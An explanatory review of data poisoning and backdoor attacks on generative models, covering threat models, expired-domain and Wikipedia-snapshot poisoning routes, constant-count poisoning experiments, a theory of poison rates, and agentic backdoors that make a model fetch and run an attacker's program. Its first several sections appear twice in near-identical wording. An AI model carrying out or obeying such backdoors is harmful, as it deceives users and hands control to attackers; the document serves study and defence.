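# Data manipulation attacks on generative models: text, images, video, audio, tables and spatial data, and how to test for them over time

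## What is a data manipulation attack on a generative model?

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images, video, sound or other data resembling the examples it learned from. Chatbots, image generators and speech synthesisers are all generative models. A data manipulation attack adds or alters data that the model trains on or reads when it answers. An attacker can do this by adding or editing a web page that a crawler will later collect, or a document in a company's search index, without breaking into the developer's computers or accessing the model.

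These attacks are possible because a model learns its behaviour from examples rather than from written rules. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers, until its output fits the examples. Anyone who changes the examples therefore has some influence on how the model behaves.

### Where data enters

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its current taxonomy of attacks, in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), separates attacks during training from attacks during use. Data reaches a generative model at roughly four points across those two periods.

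Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most data. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a language model with 520 billion parameters would need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Developers scrape this text from a wide range of public sources, and no staff could read it all. Fine-tuning follows, using a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as requests paired with good answers. Many developers then add preference feedback. People compare several answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and developers train the generator further to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Both fine-tuning and feedback data may come from large numbers of outside participants.

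The fourth point is the context, which is everything the model is given when it answers: the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, sometimes worked examples, and any documents the surrounding software has looked up. Material in the context does not change the model's parameters, so its influence ends when it drops out of the context, but that influence can still be strong. Vassilev and colleagues point out that language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so a sentence in a looked-up document can work as a command. Manipulating such documents is called retrieval poisoning.

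Data poisoning is a data manipulation attack in which the attacker alters training data, or a context that takes its place. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that some researchers use the term only for altering training data, while others include attacks in which the attacker also changes the training procedure and gives the victim a finished model. The review calls this second kind of attack model poisoning.

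Jailbreaking is a different kind of attack from data poisoning. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt that gets the model to produce something its developer has forbidden, and needs only the ability to send requests. In data poisoning, the user is more often the victim, and the attacker may have tampered with the data months earlier. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) groups the two together because data acts on a model in both, but treats them as distinct attacks. They can overlap, since poisoned feedback data can plant a word that later works as a universal jailbreak for anyone who types it.

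Making fake media is not in itself a data manipulation attack. Someone who uses an image generator to forge a photograph of a politician has not tampered with any training data, and the generator is working normally. The forgery becomes a data manipulation attack only if someone plants it where another model will learn from it or look it up.

### Three aims, on one example

Suppose an online marketplace fine-tunes a language model to write product descriptions. It has 20,000 training pairs, each a specification sheet with a matching description, and the sellers on the marketplace supply them. One seller is malicious. (The example and its figures are invented.)

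The seller might want to make the model worse in general. He submits pairs in which the description belongs to some other product, and with enough of them the model starts describing features a product doesn't have, such as sleeve length for a kettle. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning and trace it to attacks on security software. In one early case, attackers filled training examples of spam with words from legitimate mail, so that the filter began to block good messages. Attacks with this aim are usually the easiest to detect, because ordinary quality measures drop. Crude versions may also need a large share of the data.

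The attacker may instead want to change only what the model writes about one product. His training pairs all concern a rival's kettle, and each description mentions that it tends to overheat. The finished model writes well about everything except that kettle. This is called targeted poisoning, and a quality check on a random sample of products will probably miss it.

The remaining aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. The seller submits specification sheets for many kinds of goods, each containing the odd phrase "harbour-grade finish" and paired with a description that ends in a link to his shop. The model learns to connect the phrase with the link. Afterwards, he can add the phrase to the sheet for a tent or a toaster, and the model will include the link in its description. The model works normally on sheets without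 the phrase. BadNets, the best-known early demonstration, was published in 2017 and used a small visual patch as the trigger in image classifiers.

This kind of backdoor requires the attacker to act twice, first on the training data and then on a later input. A targeted attack needs only the first step, since the victim brings up the targeted subject. The distinction is less clear for language models, because a trigger can be a topic or a style of sentence that users produce without the attacker's help. Fendley and colleagues also allow for an "identity trigger", where the attacker leaves the input unchanged.

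Four quantities describe such an attack. The first two are the poison count, which is the number of manipulated items, and the poison rate, which is their share of all the data. If 50 of the marketplace's 20,000 pairs are the seller's, the count is 50 and the rate is 0.25%. If the marketplace then grows its collection to two million pairs and he adds none, the count stays at 50 but the rate falls to 0.0025%. It matters a lot which of the two determines whether the attack succeeds. In one result, about 250 poisoned documents were enough for language models of quite different sizes, which suggests that it is sometimes the count.

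The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended result occurs. If the marketplace runs 200 fresh sheets containing the phrase and 170 descriptions carry the link, the rate is 85%. It should also run sheets without the phrase, since a link that appears in every description is not a backdoor. Clean performance is how well the manipulated model does on ordinary inputs without the trigger, ideally compared with a model trained on unpoisoned data. Accuracy is a suitable measure for a classifier. Testing a generator requires deciding what makes a good description, and Fendley and colleagues recommend allowing several measures at once. Testers also have to define a successful attack, because counting the exact link, any mention of the shop, or a generally favourable tone would give three different rates for the same model.

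### What the attacker controls

Every experiment uses a threat model, which is a set of stated assumptions about what the attacker knows, controls and wants. What the attacker controls varies most across experiments, and it is the first thing to check when a paper reports a high success rate.

At the weak end, the attacker controls only the content of a few public web pages, not whether a crawler collects them, whether a filter removes them, or how anyone trains on them. With image datasets, he may control only the picture in each example, because the dataset has already fixed the caption.

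A contributor to a dataset has more control over the data. Examples include the malicious seller, a volunteer who records sentences for a speech collection, and a paid rater who compares answers. Contributors often set both the input and the desired output, which makes it much easier to teach the model a false connection. The size of their share and any review by the collector limit what they can do.

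Someone who controls the whole fine-tuning run, such as an outside firm that the marketplace hires, chooses every example and how often the model sees it, so the poison rate can be anything up to 100%. They may also alter the training procedure itself, in which case data poisoning starts to overlap with model poisoning.

An attacker who publishes the model is in the strongest position. They can train it, test it until the backdoor works reliably, and upload it for others to download. The victim receives the model's parameters but no training data to inspect. Further training does not always remove the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite studies in which backdoors persisted after users fine-tuned a model for their own purposes or gave it more safety training.

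What attackers know is separate from what they control. A "white-box" attacker knows the model, its data and its training method, while a "black-box" attacker knows little or nothing about them. According to Fendley and colleagues, many papers on data poisoning assume that the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can therefore rehearse the attack beforehand. This assumption is more plausible for an insider than for someone who controls only a few web pages.

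### Two routes into web-scale datasets

For years, an obvious objection to attacks through web pages was that the attacker had no clear way to know whether his page would end up in anyone's training data. Hundreds of papers had assumed that it would. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways an attacker could know this.

The first depends on how publishers distribute large image datasets. Because of storage, privacy and copyright concerns, they often release only a list of web addresses with captions, and users download the images themselves. The images at those addresses can change after the list is published. If a domain expires because its owner stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and serve whatever they like to everyone who later downloads the dataset. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because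 the curator and the later user see different content at the same address.

At 2023 prices, $60 worth of expired domains would have given an attacker control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned pictures. Because COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains the day it was released, and those domains cost less than $1,000 in total. To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset, returned only "not found" errors, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs that anyone had already used this attack and found none.

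To test whether so small a share could matter, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in a local copy of LAION-400M and left the captions unchanged. The model they trained on it misclassified the chosen image in 60% of trials. When the aim was to make a safety filter flag a harmless image as unsafe, the attack worked in over 90%. The experiment supports the claim that tiny poison rates can affect training at this scale. But the model matches images to text and doesn't generate them, so the experiment doesn't show how such rates would affect an image generator.

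The second route, frontrunning, needs only brief access to a page. Many language datasets include Wikipedia, and developers take its text from periodic snapshots because the site forbids crawling of its live pages. Editors revert most vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit that is live when the snapshot process reaches the article stays in that snapshot permanently. The timing was predictable because the process worked through articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an article's delay after the start of one snapshot gave a good estimate of its delay in the next. Most predictions were accurate to within about half an hour, while roughly 32% of reversions took longer than an hour.

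An attacker still has to edit an article before the snapshot captures it, but late enough that no editor reverts the change first. Allowing for both risks, Carlini and colleagues estimated that malicious edits could have entered the snapshot for 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. They based these estimates on edit logs and made no edits themselves. They concede that account bans and rate limits would probably keep a real attacker well below 6.5%, but an attacker would need only a far smaller share.

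### What has changed since

The remedy for expired domains is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. If the file changes, so does its hash. The curator publishes a hash for each picture, and the downloader discards any picture whose hash doesn't match. Six datasets, including LAION-400M, now come with hashes, and img2dataset, the most popular download tool, has an option to check them. Three large datasets released after the first version of the paper came without hashes.

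Hash checks also discard a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Websites routinely resize and re-encode images for harmless reasons, and either change alters the hash. Florian Tramèr, who co-wrote the paper, told IEEE Spectrum that for some datasets about half the images no longer match after a year. A looser check that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can craft an image to fool it. I expect many users would leave a check switched off if it discarded half their data.

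## What is a data manipulation attack on a generative model?

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images, video, sound or other data resembling the examples it learned from. Chatbots, image generators and speech synthesisers are generative models. A data manipulation attack adds or alters data that such a model trains on or reads when it answers. An attacker can do this by publishing a web page that a crawler later collects, or by placing a document in a company's search index, without breaking into the developer's computers or touching the model.

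These attacks are possible because a generative model learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that someone wrote. Training adjusts the model's parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers, until its output fits the examples, so anyone who changes the examples has some influence on how the model behaves.

### Where data enters

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its current taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), separates attacks during training from those during use. Data reaches a generative model at roughly four points within those two periods.

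Pretraining comes first and takes by far the most data. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a language model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). To get that much text, developers scrape a wide range of public sources, and no staff could read it all. Fine-tuning follows, using a much smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as requests paired with good answers. Many developers then add preference feedback. People compare several answers to the same request, a second model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and further training makes the generator more likely to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Fine-tuning and feedback data may both come from large numbers of outside participants.

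The fourth point is the context, which is everything the model is given when it answers, including the developer's standing instructions, the user's question, any worked examples, and any documents the surrounding software has looked up. Material in the context doesn't change the model's parameters, so its influence ends when it drops out of the context, but that influence can still be strong. Language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, so a sentence in a looked-up document can work as a command. Manipulating such documents is called retrieval poisoning.

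Data poisoning is a data manipulation attack that alters training data, or a context that takes its place. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) found that some researchers use the term only for altering training data, while others include attackers who also change the training procedure and give the victim a finished model. Fendley and colleagues call tampering with the procedure itself model poisoning.

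A jailbreak differs from data poisoning. In a jailbreak, the user writes a prompt that gets the model to produce something its developer has forbidden, and needs only the ability to send requests. In data poisoning, the user is more often the victim, and the attacker may have finished months earlier. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) groups the two together because data acts on a model in both, but treats them as distinct attacks. They can overlap, since poisoned feedback data can plant a word that later works as a universal jailbreak for anyone who types it.

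Making fake media is even less like a data manipulation attack. Someone who uses an image generator to forge a photograph of a politician has not tampered with any training data, and the generator is working normally. The forgery becomes a data manipulation attack only if someone plants it where another model will train on it or retrieve it.

### Three aims, on one example

Suppose an online marketplace fine-tunes a language model to write product descriptions. It has 20,000 training pairs, each a specification sheet with a matching description, and the sellers on the marketplace supply them. One seller is malicious. (The example and its figures are fictitious.)

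The seller might want the model to perform badly in general. He submits pairs in which the description belongs to a different product, and with enough of them the model starts to describe products incorrectly, for example by giving a kettle a sleeve length. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning and trace it to attacks on security software. In one early case, researchers filled training examples of spam with words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to block legitimate messages. General degradation is usually the easiest aim to detect because scores on ordinary quality measures drop. Crude attacks of this kind may also need to corrupt a large share of the data.

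The attacker may instead want to change only what the model writes about one product. All his training pairs describe a rival's kettle as prone to overheating. The finished model writes well about everything except that kettle. This is called targeted poisoning, and a quality check on a random sample of products will probably miss it.

The remaining aim is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. The seller submits specification sheets for many kinds of goods, each containing the phrase "harbour-grade finish" and paired with a description that ends in a link to his own shop. The model learns to connect the phrase with the link. He can later add the phrase to the sheet for any product, and the model will include the link in its description. On sheets without the phrase, the model behaves as it should. The first such attack,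 BadNets in 2017, used a small visual patch as the trigger in image classifiers.

This kind of backdoor requires the attacker to change both the training data and a later input. A targeted attack requires changing only the training data, because the victim supplies the subject. The distinction is less clear for language models, because a trigger can be a topic or sentence style that innocent users produce on their own. Fendley and colleagues also allow for an "identity trigger", where the attacker leaves the input unchanged.

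Two of the four quantities that describe how such an attack went are the poison count, which is the number of manipulated items, and the poison rate, which is their share of all the data. If 50 of the marketplace's 20,000 pairs are the seller's, the count is 50 and the rate is 0.25%. If the marketplace then grows its collection to two million pairs and he adds none, the count stays at 50 but the rate falls to 0.0025%. Whether success depends on the count or the rate matters a lot. In one result, about 250 documents sufficed for language models of quite different sizes, which suggests that it sometimes depends on the count.

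The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended result occurs. If the marketplace runs 200 fresh sheets containing the phrase and 170 descriptions carry the link, the rate is 85%. It should also run sheets without the phrase, since a link that appears whether or not the phrase is present is not a backdoor. Clean performance is how well the manipulated model does on ordinary inputs without the trigger, ideally compared with a model trained on unpoisoned data. Accuracy is a suitable measure for a classifier, but for a generator somebody has to decide what a good description is, and Fendley and colleagues allow for several measures at once. Somebody also has to define a successful attack, because counting the exact link, any mention of the shop, or a generally favourable tone would give three different rates for the same model.

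### What the attacker controls

Every experiment depends on a threat model, the stated assumptions about what the attacker knows, controls and wants. When a paper reports a high success rate, the first thing to check is what the attacker controls.

At the weak end, the attacker controls only the content of a few public web pages. He cannot control whether a crawler collects them, whether a filter removes them, or how anyone trains on them. With image datasets, he may be able to change only the picture in each example, because the dataset has already fixed the caption.

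A contributor to a dataset has more control over the data. Contributors include the malicious seller, a volunteer who records sentences for a speech collection, and a paid rater who compares answers. They often set both the input and the desired output, which makes it much easier to teach the model a false connection. Their influence is limited by how much of the data they supply and by whatever review the collector carries out.

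Someone who controls the whole fine-tuning run, such as an outside firm that the marketplace hires, chooses every example and how often it appears in training, so the poison rate can be up to 100%. They may also alter the training procedure, at which point data poisoning begins to overlap with model poisoning.

An attacker who publishes the model is in the strongest position. They can train it, test it until the backdoor works reliably, and upload it for others to download. The victim receives the model's parameters but may have no training data to inspect. Further training may not remove the backdoor. Vassilev and colleagues cite studies in which backdoors persisted after users fine-tuned a model or gave it additional safety training.

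Attackers differ in what they know as well as in what they control. A "white-box" attacker knows the model, its data and its training method, while a "black-box" attacker knows little or nothing about them. According to Fendley and colleagues, many papers on data poisoning assume that the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and can therefore rehearse the attack beforehand. That assumption is plausible for an insider but less plausible for someone who controls only three web pages.

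### Two routes into web-scale datasets

For years, an obvious objection to the web-page attack was that the attacker had no clear way to know whether his page would end up in anyone's training data. A very large literature simply assumed that it would. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) found two routes by which an attacker could get data into a training set.

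One attack depends on how publishers distribute large image datasets. For reasons of storage, privacy and copyright, they often release only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. The pictures at those addresses can change after the list is published. If a domain's owner stops paying for it, the domain expires and anyone can buy it. The buyer can then replace the pictures at its addresses for everyone who later downloads the dataset. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the curator and the later user see different content at the same address.

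At 2023 prices, $60 would have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned pictures. New datasets were vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, so on the day it came out, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains, which together cost less than $1,000. To find out whether people still downloaded the images on these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains per dataset, returned only "not found" errors, and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also searched two datasets for signs of earlier attacks and found none.

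Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, in a local copy of LAION-400M and left the captions unchanged. The attack made the trained model misclassify a chosen image 60% of the time. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen image as unsafe succeeded over 90% of the time. The experiment supports the claim that tiny poison rates can affect training at this scale, but because the model matches images to text rather than generating images, it doesn't show how such rates would affect an image generator.

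The other route, frontrunning, needs only brief access to a page. Language datasets commonly include Wikipedia, which developers take from periodic snapshots because the site forbids crawling of its live pages. Editors revert most vandalism quickly, but a bad edit that is live when the snapshot process reaches the article stays in that snapshot permanently. The timing was predictable because the process worked through articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, so an article's delay after the start of one snapshot gave a good estimate of its delay in the next. Most predictions were accurate to within about half an hour, and roughly 32% of reversions took longer than an hour.

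An attacker still has to edit each article before the snapshot captures it, but not so early that an editor reverts the change first. Accounting for both risks, Carlini and colleagues estimated that malicious edits could have entered the snapshot for 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one. They based these findings on edit logs and made no edits themselves. Account bans and rate limits would probably keep a real attacker below 6.5%, as they concede, but an attacker would need far fewer articles than that.

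### What has changed since

The remedy for expired domains is a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file changes at all. The curator publishes a hash for each picture, and the downloader discards any picture that doesn't match its hash. Six datasets, including LAION-400M, now come with hashes, and img2dataset, the most popular download tool, has an option to check them. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper came without hashes.

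Checking hashes also discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in a 2018 dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Websites often resize and re-encode images for harmless reasons. Florian Tramèr, a co-author of the paper, told IEEE Spectrum that for some datasets about half the images no longer match after a year. A looser check that tolerates small changes would keep more images, but an attacker can craft an image to fool it. Users therefore have a reason to leave the strict check off, since it could remove half their dataset.

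For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed visiting articles in random order over a full day, which they estimated would protect 89.5% of them, or delaying each snapshot's release by a day so that editors' corrections could be included. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper records no change to the snapshot procedure.

Official advice has moved in the same direction. Vassilev and colleagues recommend that providers publish hashes and that downloaders verify them. *AI Data Security* (2025), issued jointly by the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, also recommends keeping records of where data came from, digitally signing every revision, and getting formal certification from suppliers of datasets and models. Neither source shows how many developers follow this advice, and the tools may not be ready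 for those who want to. *TAIBOM* (2025), a proposal for cryptographically verifiable declarations of training data, finds that the common formats for listing software components have no systematic way to tie a particular version of a dataset to a particular model.

Even with better tools, a hash or signature can only show that a file matches the one recorded earlier, so a page that was already malicious when it was collected will pass the check. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoored models, still describes poisoning of web-scale datasets as "increasingly practical" and calls for methods to detect when someone has hijacked a supposedly authoritative source.

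## How many poisoned documents does it take to change a language model?

An attacker who can add text to a training set still has to know how much to write. Fendley and colleagues define an attack's efficiency as the relation between the amount of altered data and the attack's success. Until late 2025, researchers studying pretraining usually expressed that amount as a share of the data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) let the attacker control 0.1% of the training text, or a billion tokens in every trillion. In a *Nature Medicine* study of medical misinformation, the poisoned share was 0.001% of training tokens.

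Developers train larger models on more text. If an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of that text, he has to write more as models grow, and the largest models are the hardest to poison. If he needs only a fixed number of documents, he can write the same number for a model of any size and hide them among more text in the larger ones.

### A fixed share

Zhang and colleagues trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, and then used clean data to turn them into chatbots. They did this with two standard methods, supervised fine-tuning on example conversations and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Three of their attacks were backdoors that made the model write gibberish, repeat the private text in its context, or comply with harmful requests. A fourth used no trigger and taught the model a false or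 biased belief, such as a preference for one brand of printer.

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, every attack except the one on harmful requests still had a measurable effect on the finished chatbots. The gibberish attack was the strongest, working on up to 100% of prompts containing the trigger, and it still clearly worked at 0.001%.

This design couldn't show whether an attack depends on the share of poisoned data or the absolute amount, because all five models trained on 100 billion tokens and 0.1% was always 100 million tokens. It is also doubtful that an attacker could poison 0.1% of the training data. Zhang and colleagues argued that it was possible because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their source dataset, so an attacker who could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia would control about 0.27% of the whole. But *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues,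 2026) reports that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer open collection, so even someone who rewrote every article would control less than 0.1% of its documents.

### A fixed count

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the model and its training data. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. The standard amount of data was about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to make the best use of a computing budget. This ranged from 12 billion tokens for the smallest model to 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double the standard amount. Each of these eight combinations of model and dataset had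 versions with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, and they trained each version three times from different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues chose gibberish as the planted behaviour partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining, without first turning the model into a chatbot.

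The researchers measured the attack's success with perplexity, which expresses how improbable a text is according to a language model. Perplexity is the inverse of the average probability the model gave each token, with the average taken on a logarithmic scale. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. It is low for fluent prose and very high for random tokens. Each of the 72 models continued 300 test passages with and without the trigger. An attack counted as successful if the trigger raised average perplexity by more than 50, an increase at which the text had noticeably deteriorated.

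The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every model size with 250, where the rise was above 200 by the end of training. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The backdoor also appeared at a similar point in training. Models that had trained on the same number of poisoned documents were affected to a similar degree, although the largest had by that point trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

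Larger models learn from fewer examples, while extra clean data might dilute the poison, and this result could arise because the two effects happen to cancel out. The runs on half and double the data partly test this, because they change the amount of clean text without changing the model, and 250 documents worked there too. However, those runs cover only a fourfold range of data, and only at the two smaller model sizes.

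The exact number, 250, matters less than the fact that it stayed constant. Souly and colleagues tested nothing between 100 and 250 documents, so the real threshold for this attack lies somewhere in that range. The two studies' results are also closer in tokens than in their headline figures. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack clearly worked with a million poisoned tokens (0.001% of 100 billion) but not with 100,000 (0.0001%). Souly and colleagues' attack succeeded with 420,000 tokens and failed with 168,000. The match is only rough because the poisoned texts had different formats and the two teams measured success at different stages.

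### Other behaviours, and fine-tuning

Gibberish is about the simplest thing a backdoor can produce, so Souly and colleagues also tried one that made a model switch from English to German. To save money, they started from a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and continued its training on mixtures of clean and poisoned text, with poison rates from 0.1% to 5%. When they plotted the attack's success against the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, the curves for different rates were nearly identical.

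The one exception was how the poisoned examples were grouped during training. A model trains on batches of examples and updates its parameters once per batch. Packing many poisoned examples into the same batch made each one less effective, perhaps because fewer updates then included poisoned data. This probably doesn't matter much in practice, because a real attacker's pages would be scattered through the collection. But it does affect how to interpret another test in the study, in which about four consecutive batches of entirely poisoned data were enough to implant the backdoor early, midway or late in training. Each batch held 1,024 sequences, so this took about 4,000 examples. The number needed may be constant for a given behaviour and delivery method, but it isn't always 250.

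Fine-tuning showed the same pattern with smaller numbers. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chatbot, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They also planted the German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The attack's success rate there passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes.

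The paper's title calls the number of poisoned examples needed "near-constant". In the formula Souly and colleagues fitted to the Llama results, this number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset size, so going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds three or four poisoned ones for the same success rate. They warn that other formulas might fit as well. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, mattered much more than dataset size. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90.

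### What clean training removes

Training usually continues after a model has been exposed to poisoned documents. When Souly and colleagues implanted the German backdoor in Pythia and then continued training on clean text alone, the backdoor slowly weakened. How fast it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the poison earlier, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule. Some freshly poisoned models also reacted to phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Clean training removed those reactions quickly, while the real backdoor faded more slowly, which would make it harder to find by accident.

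The effect was stronger in Llama. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack success rate close to zero.

The researchers also simulated safety training with German questions answered in English. This almost eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, and around 100 such examples cut its success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. The test favoured the defender, though, because the examples trained the model directly against the planted behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose examples so precisely. The same reasoning may explain why the harmful-request backdoor disappeared from Zhang and colleagues' chatbots while the gibberish backdoor survived. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but nothing in ordinary chatbot training teaches it what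 to do after a nonsense trigger.

Souly and colleagues did not train any of their 72 models further after pretraining. Their 250-document result therefore applies to models that have only been pretrained, while most people use models that have had further training.

### A theory of the poison rate

A separate line of work measures how much worse a model becomes on ordinary text as the poison rate rises. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether some of the data was corrupted, and compared their perplexity on clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was roughly proportional to the poison rate raised to a power. The exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and length of training.

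By a simple argument, the exponent should have been 2. Clean training ends near a minimum of the loss, the quantity that training reduces. A little poison moves the parameters away from that minimum by a distance proportional to the poison rate. Close to a smooth minimum, the loss rises with the square of the distance, so halving the poison rate should cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the training objective depends smoothly on the poison rate around a well-defined minimum. So an explanation of a fractional exponent must involve something that is not smooth.

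The proposed explanation starts from heavy-tailed data, in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. It also assumes that training has a cut-off that limits the influence of any extreme example. A high cut-off keeps more of the rare clean information but gives poisoned examples more influence. The best cut-off changes with the poison rate, and this change produces the fractional exponent.

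The theory has an exact solution for a simplified form of linear regression, in which each training example informs only one of the model's parameters and the poisoned examples carry shifted labels. A number *q* describes the tail of the data, with the chance of a value larger than *t* equal to *t* to the power of minus *q*. The damage then follows one of two laws.

- If the number of parameters and the number of examples grow in proportion, the exponent is *q*/(*q* + 2). Each parameter gets only a handful of clean examples, so a single poisoned one can throw it far off.
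- If examples become plentiful relative to parameters before the poison rate shrinks, the exponent is 2 − 2/*q*. Every parameter then gets many clean examples, which dilute the poison.

For *q* = 2, the exponents are 1/2 and 1, so cutting the poison rate a hundredfold would reduce the damage tenfold in the first case and a hundredfold in the second. Simulations of the regression matched both predictions.

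The extension from regression to language models is much less certain. It assumes that limited training time acts like the cut-off, that the loss has a heavy-tailed range of nearly flat directions, and that real training runs end at about a crossover point in the theory. Halder and colleagues offer some numerical evidence for the second assumption and present the extension as a hypothesis.

These experiments don't test the constant-count finding, because they measured no backdoors and used higher poison rates than research on attacks does. The two results are compatible. If an attacker plants the same 420,000 tokens in ever larger collections, the poison rate falls, and so should the general damage, other things being equal. The backdoor could work as well as before while leaving even less trace in ordinary quality tests. The theory does suggest that the constant count doesn't apply to every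 attack. If an attacker wants to make a model worse at everything, the damage probably depends on the poison rate, and a few hundred documents would do very little.

### From 13 billion parameters to frontier models

Souly and colleagues conclude that poisoning gets easier as models grow, because attackers have more places to plant text but need nearly the same number of documents. Their experiments support this for simple behaviours in models trained on unfiltered data, without later training. Two papers from 2026 relax some of those conditions.

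Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over its rival, for instance one aircraft maker over another. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to the favourable answer, compared with a clean model of the same size. They report the amount of poison as a share of the training data, but they gave larger models proportionally more data, so their results can also be used to check the effect of the number of poisoned tokens. The table pairs models that received similar numbers of poisoned tokens at poison rates ten times apart. The token counts are calculated from their stated 40 training tokens per parameter.

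| Model size | Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Shift after pretraining | Shift after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 points | +5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 points | +1.5 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 points | +2.7 points |

After pretraining, similar numbers of poisoned documents produced similar shifts, although the larger model was trained on eleven times as much text. This result independently supports the finding of Souly and colleagues, using a different attack that has no trigger. But the models are small, and the shift levels off at around 20 points, which would hide differences at high poison counts. After clean fine-tuning, however, the results differed by model size, with the larger model losing most of the bias and the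 smaller one keeping a good part of it.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend, with the attack succeeding more often on larger models. They tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which a model that operates a computer through typed commands downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server. After poisoned pretraining, the models went through clean supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. At a poison rate of 0.1%, with an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the attack succeeded on 13.1% of test prompts for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% for the one with 1.7 billion and 92.7% for the one with 4 billion. This measure favours the attacker, because a prompt counts as a success if any one of 32 attempts produces the command.

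It is hard to say why the two papers' trends diverge, because the papers differ in many ways. One planted a mild preference, while the other planted a specific response to a specific signal. Hu and colleagues also trained every model size on the same 100 billion tokens, so their smallest model had far more clean text per parameter than their largest. It is not yet clear whether larger models retain the effects of poisoning more or less than smaller ones through later training.

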